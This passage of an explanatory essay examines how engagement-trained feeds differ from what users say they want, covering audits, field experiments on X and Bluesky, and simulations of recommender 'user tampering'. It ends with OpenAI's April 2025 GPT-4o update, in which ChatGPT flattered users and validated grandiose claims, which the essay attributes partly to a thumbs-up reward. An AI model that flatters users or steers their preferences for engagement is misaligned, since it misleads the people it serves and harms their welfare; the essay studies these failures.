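The feed ranked by stated preference contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement feed, and it was less partisan and less hostile. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

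A left-leaning reader would thus see fewer posts from the right and fewer that insult the left, but about as many that insult the right. Such a feed gives readers what they ask for, but anyone who wants social media to expose people to opposing views would consider this a fault.

We can't tell from the simulation how bad this would be in practice. The third feed drew on only about 18 posts, about half of which engagement ranking had picked. Readers might welcome civil posts from opponents, but there may have been few in the pool, and a real service has far more posts to choose from.

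The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side. Suppose a reader says "yes" to 12 posts, four of them hostile. Picking ten of the 12 at random would include 3.3 hostile posts on average. Taking the eight others first leaves room for only two hostile ones, and the feed still contains only posts she said she wanted. In the study's data, this version greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side. But nobody used either version, so we don't know whether people would have spent less time on them.

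### An impulsive self and a reflective self

An analogy in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) may help explain why people would spend more time on a feed whose posts they hardly prefer. It compares a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The guests may have loved the crisps, or they may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

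Their model divides a user into two selves who share one feed.

- The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability *q*.
- Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability *p*, it moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness".

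The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Once it has lost interest, the impulsive self continues for another *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, or *p*/(1 − *p*), items. These extra items cost *W* each and give the reflective self nothing. So, on average,

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective self anticipates the extra items and doesn't open the app at all if its expected welfare is negative.

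With *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, the user wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the service makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness *p* | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
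| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A company that judged each change by session length would approve every step up to 15 items, and then see the user quit "cold turkey". Just before that point, when engagement is highest, the user gains nothing from visiting.

If the service instead leaves *p* at 0 and offers content that holds the reflective self's interest for 13 items, the session is just as long, but welfare is 13 × 0.5, or 6.5, instead of 2. A company can't distinguish the two cases by session length alone, even if it runs a perfect A/B test and cares only about its users' welfare.

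Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement and welfare can rise together, up to a point, when moreish content, which tempts the impulsive self, also gives the reflective self more value. They prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Otherwise, a feed can get more use than the one that is best for users, either by being more moreish or by holding people's interest for longer with less valuable items, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

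They suggest using surveys to find out which situation a service is in. If people report more satisfaction after longer sessions, engagement is probably a fair guide. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable, but users find it too hard to stop. This use of surveys requires far fewer answers than training a ranking model on them.

The model shows how people's behaviour can differ from what is good for them, but it contains no data on how often this happens. It also assumes that the reflective self's judgement is the right measure of welfare. The Twitter audit didn't measure impulse, so people might spend longer on the ranked feed for some other reason.

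### Quick choices and slow ones

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested the related idea that algorithms pick up more bias when they learn from quick, automatic choices. The researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of strangers' recommendations, and randomly gave each recommendation a stranger's name that suggested a race and gender. To vary the time pressure, they gave some people five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, and others 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

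People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people in a hurry, the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same people. The algorithm trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices placed them about one position higher.

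Ranking can turn a small bias into a large difference in position. If the predicted click rates of neighbouring films are a tenth of a percentage point apart, an advantage of half a point lifts a film by about five places. People then choose more often from the top of the list, which adds position bias to the original bias.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, fits the theory less well. Own-group recommendations had an advantage of 0.8 points among unhurried participants and 0.5 among hurried ones, and neither figure was statistically significant. Yet the algorithm trained on hurried choices favoured own-group recommendations by 3.3 positions, compared with 1.9 for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which makes a faint bias easier to detect. That can explain why both algorithms were biased, but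 not why hurried choices produced the more biased algorithm when hurried participants were apparently no more biased than unhurried ones.

A larger experiment could help settle this. In a registry entry also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned two tests with 1,600 white men each, one with a five-minute rush and the other with a one-minute rush. Each test was large enough to detect a difference of 2.1 percentage points between hurried and unhurried bias. The first experiment found a difference of only 1.7 points, and that estimate is rather uncertain because the sample was smaller. The entry, last updated in July 2025, has no results.

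Agan and colleagues also looked for the pattern on Facebook. They expected people to scroll through friends' posts fairly automatically but to think more before adding a friend, and a survey of 300 users supported this. For 662 American users, they recorded the first 60 posts in the News Feed and asked how much each person wanted to see each friend's post. Among posts that users said they wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those by friends of the user's own race higher. They found no such bias in "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends. Results were similar in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims.

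The two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them, so the comparison is suggestive at best. People may also have overstated their interest in posts by friends of another race to please the interviewer, which would make an unbiased ranking look biased. The researchers reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that the same politeness should have affected answers about friend suggestions. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because for friend suggestions they asked how familiar the person was, which gives people less reason to flatter themselves than a question about what they want to see.

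Agan and colleagues found that people's stated preferences favoured their own racial or religious group less than Facebook's ranking did. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues found the reverse for political groups. Ranking by stated preference removed opponents' posts. They suggest that people may favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. If so, asking people to think before they answer won't necessarily bring more of the other side's posts into their feeds.

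### How far to trust the audit

The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than regular Twitter users. Of the participants, 53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of regular Twitter users in a large national election survey from 2020. Including those who only leaned left, 77% were on the left. The sample still included 188 people on the right, and the ranked feed made both groups feel worse about their opponents. The skewed sample therefore matters more for the size of the effects than for their direction.

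Ten posts per feed is also very few, although the results were similar when the researchers used only the first five. A bigger problem is that participants had to read and rate every post, whereas on Twitter they could have scrolled past the ones that annoyed them. The survey took about half an hour, so some people may have stopped thinking carefully, but the researchers excluded anyone who failed their attention checks.

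Each set of ratings describes one moment. Over months, the ranking may influence whom people follow and lead authors to write angrier posts, and both would also change the chronological feed. The audit would then underestimate the total effect of ranking by engagement. But feeling worse about opponents just after reading a post is not the same as a lasting change of attitude. The company has replaced its ranking system since 2023, so the results don't describe X today.

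A more basic objection is that survey answers may be aspirational, like the interests people select in a news app, and that people may enjoy some of the angry political posts they say they don't want. The audit can't rule this out, but its results don't look like simple politeness. People trying to appear fair-minded would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as attacks on themselves, but the users surveyed didn't. The same question also produced different results for two kinds of posts, so a general habit of giving respectable answers can't explain everything.

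Even if the answers are partly aspirational, a service shouldn't necessarily ignore them. Someone who wants to read less political abuse has a real preference, just as someone who wants to smoke less does. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive way to know anyone's "true" preferences.

### Hiding toxic posts

Experiments that change people's feeds avoid some of these problems, because they can measure what people do as well as what they say. One such experiment ran in the summer of 2022, and one of its four researchers describes it in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. For six weeks, a browser extension tracked the activity of 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a random group of them, it also hid toxic posts and comments. An algorithm scored each text from 0 to 1, and the extension hid anything that scored 0.2 or more,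 meaning that at least two people in ten would probably find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

People with less toxic feeds used them less. Their time on Facebook fell by about 9%, and they saw and clicked on fewer ads there. Across all three sites, an index of engagement that included time, reactions, posts and clicks fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Some of the lost time went to other sites, such as Reddit. Their own posts were also less toxic.

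If use revealed welfare, this would mean that the extension had made people worse off. That may be true for some of them, because the threshold was low, and if two people in ten find a post rude, the other eight may still enjoy it. The researchers then ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, varying how toxic the posts were. They measured engagement by whether people clicked to see the comments, and welfare by asking how much money people would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts.

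People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The effect on the price they asked to read similar posts was mixed, but some toxic posts raised it. Those posts therefore attracted clicks while making people worse off by their own valuation. A price is a useful alternative to a rating because someone who overstates her dislike of toxic posts risks losing a paid task. However, the task was short, the researchers selected the posts, and the results don't show how much of the 9% drop on Facebook was time that people were glad to get back.

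### A feed with less from extreme users

A study that *Nature* published in 2026 changed the ranking itself, and did so for long enough to address the Twitter audit's focus on single moments. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which William Brady led. It involved 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds:

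- one that ranked posts by predicted engagement;
- one that showed the newest posts first;
- one that gave less prominence to people who post extremely often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. This result supports the audit's finding, and it comes from a different network and an algorithm whose workings the researchers knew. People with the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents, and they underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts.

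The third feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. After the election, people who had it said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. In the browser experiment, people spent less time on sites with fewer toxic posts. The two results are compatible because people can enjoy a feed more and still spend less time on it, as the model of the two selves predicts when a service becomes less moreish.

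Brady argues that companies may not have to choose between a healthier feed and one people like. The study gives some support for this, but a company that sells advertising would also want to know how the feed affects the time people spend on the platform. The engagement feed made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared, which suggests that a company might lose little by giving it up. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and two months may be too short for habits to change. The third feed made several changes at once, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people enjoyed it more because it had fewer posts from the loudest users, fewer insults or more constructive posts.

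## Political news on Google and X: clicks and political views

The Twitter and Bluesky studies asked people how they felt about the political posts in their feeds. A service that has only clicks must infer people's politics from what they open. Even if it correctly infers which side a reader is on, it may be wrong about whether she liked what she read. Some critics also worry that feeds trained on clicks push people towards views that are easier to cater for.

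### What a political click says about the clicker

Suppose a news site shows a story praising a party's tax plan to equal numbers of the party's supporters and opponents. Supporters open it 6% of the time and opponents 3%.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See the story | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Open it | 60 | 30 |
| Don't open it | 940 | 970 |

Of the 90 people who click, 60 support the party, so a reader who clicks has a two-thirds chance of being a supporter. A missing click is almost no evidence of a reader's views, since 49% of the people who didn't click are supporters too.

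Each click doubles the odds of support, because supporters are twice as likely to click. After clicks on three such stories, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or eight to one, which makes support eight-ninths likely. This assumes that the clicks are independent: within each group, people who open one story are no more likely than others to open the next. Suppose instead that all the opponents' clicks come from a tenth of them, such as journalists and rival campaigners, who open 30% of these stories. Out of a million opponents, 2,700 would then open all three stories, compared with 216 out of a million supporters, and three clicks would make support only 7% likely. That is an extreme case, and some supporters also click unusually often, but a long record of clicks can be weaker evidence than it looks.

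The chance that a reader who clicks supports the party also depends on who reads the site. If only 200 of every 1,000 readers support the party, they produce 12 clicks and the other 800 produce 24, so only a third of the clicks come from supporters.

With enough clicks, and a survey to check its guesses against, a company could still predict affiliation quite well. The prediction works because the two camps have different habits, whether or not those habits reflect political views. Older people, for example, tend to visit more right-leaning news sites, so age helps to predict what someone reads even though it is not a political opinion. In the example, a third of the clicks come from opponents, and some of the supporters who clicked may have disliked the plan. This may not matter to a campaign deciding where to send leaflets, but a feed that treats every click as a request for more will send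 the 30 opponents more praise for a party they oppose.

### Why people open news from the other side

Identical clicks can have different causes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who both open the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the photos. Since their click records are the same, a recommender system has no basis for treating them differently, even though an article on national politics is more likely to appeal to Alice.

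A result's position on the page also affects whether people click it. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compared visits to news sites that came through Google Search with visits that didn't. It placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how mixed each site's audience was by the variance of its visitors' positions. The average variance was 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits, so a typical visitor was about 1.9 points from the audience's average instead of 1.7. The study also found that a result's rank mattered more than whether people knew the source. Someone looking for the details of a new law may click the top link even if it leads to a newspaper she would never buy.

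The difference in audiences is modest, and the comparison wasn't randomized, so people may have used Google for different kinds of news. The comparison also doesn't show how often people open opposing sources to argue with them or to monitor the other side. The earlier study of online news readers found that some clicks come from people who dislike what they open.

### What Google showed and what people chose

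To interpret political clicks, it helps to know what else people could have clicked on. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, recorded both during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. (This is a different Robertson from the one who led the Upworthy study.) Volunteers answered a survey about their politics and installed a browser extension, and the researchers measured three things:

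- exposure, the links on the Google results pages that appeared on people's screens
- follows, the results that people then opened
- overall engagement, the pages people visited anywhere on the web, however they got there.

They scored each news site by who had shared its links on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). For results pages, they gave more weight to links near the top. Each gap in the table is the difference between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

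| | 2018 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants with exposure data | 276 | 459 |
| Google results pages | 105,327 | 227,659 |
| Gap in exposure | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Gap in follows | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Gap in overall engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The two groups differed more in the news they opened than in the news Google showed them, which was fairly similar. These figures come from the preprint. *Nature* published the study in 2023 with the same conclusion but slightly smaller samples (275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University).

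Even the largest gap is only about a tenth of the two-point scale, roughly the distance between Salon and Jacobin, which are both well to the left. These averages don't suggest that the two sides read entirely different news. But they don't show how much individuals varied, so we can't use them to work out how accurately a single visit would predict someone's party.

When the researchers controlled for people's age and other characteristics and for the wording of their searches, strong Republicans still clicked on results that leaned further right than those independents clicked on, by 0.09 points in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats' clicks didn't differ significantly from independents' clicks. One possible reason is that Google mostly returns large national news outlets, which score slightly left of zero on this scale, so a Democrat and an independent may click on the same familiar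 outlets.

News from unreliable sites was rare at every stage. In 2018, at least one such site appeared on 2.05% of the average participant's results pages, and 3.03% of the news they visited overall came from such sites. Twelve percent of participants accounted for 90% of the visits to unreliable news. Strong Republicans generally visited more unreliable news than strong Democrats, although Google didn't show them more of it.

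Robertson and colleagues conclude that people's own choices, more than Google's ranking, lead them to partisan news. Their study is good evidence against the idea that Google traps users in a "filter bubble", where an algorithm shows people only what they already agree with. It is weaker evidence that people chose their news freely, because overall engagement includes pages they reached through social feeds, which have their own algorithms. The partisanship scores also apply to whole sites, so someone who checks a football result on Fox News counts as having read right-leaning news. The researchers recorded what people opened but did not ask whether they agreed with it.

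### Russell's claim about predictable users

People start a Google search by typing what they want, whereas a social feed selects posts for them and can adjust its selections based on how they respond over months. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that training such a feed on clicks therefore rewards it for changing people.

An invented example shows why a service can get more clicks from users whose choices are easier to predict. A moderate reader opens 5% of political stories from either side. A committed partisan opens 9% of stories from her own side and 1% from the other. If a service picked stories at random, both would click 5% of the time. If it knew the partisan's side, it could show her only those stories and get 9%, but knowing the moderate's tastes wouldn't help. Turning the moderate into a partisan would therefore bring four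 more clicks per 100 impressions. If the change required showing her 20 stories that she opened only 2% of the time, the service would lose 0.6 clicks and recover them within 15 further impressions.

Yahoo's LinUCB would gain nothing from that loss, because it scores each choice only by whether the visitor clicks on that story. Researchers call such a system myopic. Other systems use reinforcement learning to maximize total reward over a long series of choices, so they can give up clicks now for more clicks later. A myopic system may still change people's views by accident if the stories that get clicks are also persuasive.

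In written testimony to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell said that theory and simulations suggest recommenders maximize engagement by "learning to manipulate the user through a long-term process of behavior change". He said that common sense suggests people with extreme views are more predictable, so one would expect more polarization, but that the companies' secrecy made it impossible to test this on a large scale. New Statesman (2021) reported that in a BBC lecture two years before the testimony, he had said the algorithms had already learned to manipulate users.

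A system that optimizes for the long term clearly could gain from making people more predictable, but it is much less clear that current systems have learned how. Changing someone's politics is hard, and the gain may be tiny compared with the gain from matching the tastes they already have. A feed full of extreme posts wouldn't prove that a system had learned to make people more predictable, because such posts may get clicks immediately whether or not they change anyone.

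Users with extreme views may not be more predictable than moderate ones. The clicks of a reader who opens only centrist analysis are as easy to predict as those of a reader who opens only far-left analysis.

### Two simulations of changing preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a reinforcement learning system would learn this kind of manipulation, which they call user tampering. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five simulated users has a starting probability of clicking on each type of source. The "strong left" user clicks on left-wing stories 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. Whenever the system recommends a story from the opposing side, the user becomes more likely to click on stories from her own side, up to 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies in which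 seeing a lot of opposing content made some people more polarized.

The system learned a three-stage strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed stories from the opposing side, although the user clicked on few of them. In the second half, it showed stories from the user's own side, which she now opened more often. It did the same with partisan users who weren't in its training. With the centrist user, whom the rule doesn't affect, it recommended centrist stories.

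By a rough calculation, the detour can bring more clicks. If the strong left user's tastes stayed the same, showing her 30 left-wing stories would bring 12 clicks on average. Suppose the system instead shows her seven left-wing stories, then eight right-wing ones that raise her left-wing click rate to 75%, and then 15 more left-wing ones. The expected total is 2.8 + 0.8 + 11.25, or about 14.9 clicks.

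In the simulation, the system gained little by manipulating users. A simple rule that recommended sources at random for the first third of the simulation, then stuck with the most-clicked one, earned similar rewards, though its random picks would also have polarized users a little. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because the system repeatedly learned to manipulate users anyway. But a system that can find such a small gain with five users and three sources might be unable to detect it among millions of users and posts.

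Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) directly compared myopic and long-term systems in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Russell is one of the four authors, and this is the paper he cited to the Senate. Each simulated user's preference is a direction, like a compass bearing, and users mostly choose items that point the same way. Users start near 130°. The researchers made users' choices more predictable when their preferences are near 80°, and especially near 270°. They also assumed that users drift towards preferences they expect the service to satisfy.

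The long-term system drove users' preferences to a single region far from where they had started. The myopic system had a similar but much weaker effect. The table shows how well the chosen items matched users' preferences, added up over the simulation. The last column is for a long-term system that was also rewarded for matching the preferences users started with and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

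| Match with | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term, modified reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system is the best by a wide margin on the usual measure of engagement, shown in the first row. But what it gave users had about zero value when judged by the preferences they started with. A company that recorded only whether people liked what they were getting would never notice this, because the system had changed what they liked.

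Modifying the reward prevented most of this. Engagement was about 30% lower, at 5.28 compared with 7.49, a loss that the paper calls slight but few companies would. Staying close to people's old preferences isn't always good for them, since people also change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues say they wouldn't want a system that tried to keep preferences fixed.

Both simulations show what a long-term system would learn if people changed in the assumed ways, but neither provides evidence that people do. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting where manipulation would benefit the system, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

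### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An experiment on X, run without the company's involvement, showed that a feed can change some political views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited American users through the survey company YouGov in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned people to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then asked about their views.

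Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. In both cases, they compared people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

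| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. If views followed a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle to being more conservative than about 55% of the others. This is a small shift for one person, but a noticeable one after seven weeks of using a feed that most users have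 by default.

Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. These estimates were precise, so a large effect is unlikely. Party loyalty is often part of a person's identity, and it probably changes more slowly than an opinion about a prosecution or a foreign leader.

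The algorithm's selections help explain the direction of the shift. A browser extension saved the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Compared with the other feed, the algorithmic feed had about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal ones. It also had 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. The algorithm showed more conservative political content to Democrats as well, but their views hardly changed. Most of the effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

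### Why switching off didn't reverse the effect

People who left the algorithmic feed didn't move back to the left, although one might expect them to if the algorithm moves people to the right. Their combined index changed by 0.017 standard deviations. The P value implies a margin of error of about 0.045 either way, which rules out a change of −0.12. A small sample doesn't explain the result, because three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as started without it.

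Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed are part of the explanation. Among those who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account after the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase in follows of activist accounts came entirely from conservative ones. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, and the chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so they can still see much of what the algorithm led them to.

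The researchers also looked at the chronological feeds of people who had started on that feed. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of those who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who hadn't. There was no such difference before the experiment. The 60% figure is uncertain because only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study.

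Newly followed accounts probably don't explain the whole shift. The share of people with a negative view of Zelensky rose by twice as many percentage points as the share following at least one conservative account. People who already followed conservative accounts may have started following more of them, but the algorithmic feed also shows posts from accounts that users don't follow, and those posts could have persuaded people directly.

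The people who started on each feed may also differ. Choosing the chronological feed takes some effort, and those who had chosen it were older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the researchers can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger wish for control.

It is also hard to tell from the new follows whether people's preferences changed or were only revealed. Someone who starts following a conservative activist may have come to agree with him, or may have always agreed and only now discovered him. In the second case, exposure bias would have kept that preference from showing in their earlier clicks. But the answers about Trump and Ukraine don't have this problem, because everyone answered the same survey questions and random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups had different views to begin with.

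The experiment supports only part of Russell's argument. A feed changed what some people thought, but it didn't measurably make them more hostile to the other party, and nobody tested whether their clicks became easier to predict.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The result on X seems to conflict with a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. Academics working with Meta moved consenting users from algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. The Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users then spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and level of polarization didn't detectably change.

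Other experiments in the same collaboration gave people less content from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that these changes didn't affect attitudes either.

But the experiment with chronological feeds only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no effect when tested on X either. The participants had already used the algorithmic feeds, perhaps for years, and kept the friends and pages they had found there. The finding is good evidence that a few months without the algorithm won't undo any effects it has had, but much weaker evidence about what happens when someone first encounters it.

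Studies in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because leaving removes the followed accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which giving up Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, giving it up seemed to lower support for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But leaving also changes how people spend their time, so these studies support the explanation only indirectly.

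X's algorithm showed people more political posts than its chronological feed did, while Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms showed them fewer. All three platforms rewarded engagement, so that doesn't by itself determine whether people see more politics.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved one kind of post instead of changing the whole feed. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people used X with a browser extension installed. A large language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down the feed as people browsed. This altered affective polarization, whereas switching X's algorithm on or off for seven weeks had not.

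The two findings are compatible. Switching the algorithm on changed many things, including the amount of entertainment and news, and some of those changes may have offset others. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of the type of post most likely to affect how people feel about their opponents. Their experiment shows that the position of such posts matters, but it does not show how prominent they would be under a different ranking system.

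### Why training on clicks is hard to isolate

None of these experiments shows how training on clicks affects political views. Clicks were only one of many signals X used to rank posts. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the effects may depend on what a platform's owner wants. Their experiment would have produced much the same results if X had deliberately promoted conservative posts, whatever the system had learned from clicks. The experiment on Facebook and Instagram also compared a whole algorithm with no algorithm. Piccardi and colleagues left the training of X's algorithm unchanged and reordered posts according to their content.

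Like the Twitter audit, these experiments do not measure how the ranking affects what people post, and those effects reach every feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes how designers, users and authors adapt to one another, and gives the example of American politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

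A proper test would give two random groups feeds drawn from the same posts under the same rules. The first group's feed would come from a system trained to get the next click, and the second group's from a system trained to get the most clicks over several months. Researchers would survey people's views before and after, and would also check whether the second group's clicks had become easier to predict. A third group, with a system trained on something else, such as survey answers, would help show what clicks contribute compared with other signals. A browser extension can reorder the posts a platform sends but can't retrain the platform's model, so this test would need the company's cooperation.

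## ChatGPT's thumbs-up: one-tap approval as a reward

The feeds in the earlier sections could only choose among existing posts, stories and videos, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so training that rewards approval can teach it to use whatever wording pleases the user. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update days after releasing it because the chatbot had become sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with people even when this made its answers less accurate or its advice worse. OpenAI partly blamed a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

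### The April 2025 update

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model at the time. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, people posted examples of the new behaviour. Fortune described a screenshot in which someone claimed to be "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI later acknowledged that the updated model had problems besides flattery, such as fuelling people's anger and urging them to act on impulse.

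By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the update wasn't working as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

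The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed ChatGPT's memory, and used fresher training data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how that could happen. The model can give a candid answer or a flattering one, and the total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and the signal from users' taps.

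| | Main signal | Taps | Total at 80:20 | Total at 70:30 | Total at 60:40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

If two changes each move ten points of weight from the main signal to thumbs-up taps, the candid answer still ranks first after either change alone, but the flattering answer ranks first after both. OpenAI didn't give its actual weights.

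### Why the tests looked favourable

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users and measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The test could hardly have revealed the problem, because it used some of the same evidence as the training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them.

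Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company released it anyway because the users in the test had liked it, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. According to four of them, users in the A/B test preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep the conversation going. Employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

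The rise in daily return suggests that return visits, which Bing adopted to fix misleading A/B tests, may also mislead. People may come back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

Many people complained about a version that the test users had liked, possibly because compliments are pleasant at first but become tiresome when repeated. Ratings of single answers would miss this. People could also see from each other's screenshots that ChatGPT was praising everyone.

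### How much of OpenAI's explanation is established

The screenshots are good evidence that ChatGPT behaved this way, but not of the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check this by retraining the model without the extra signal.

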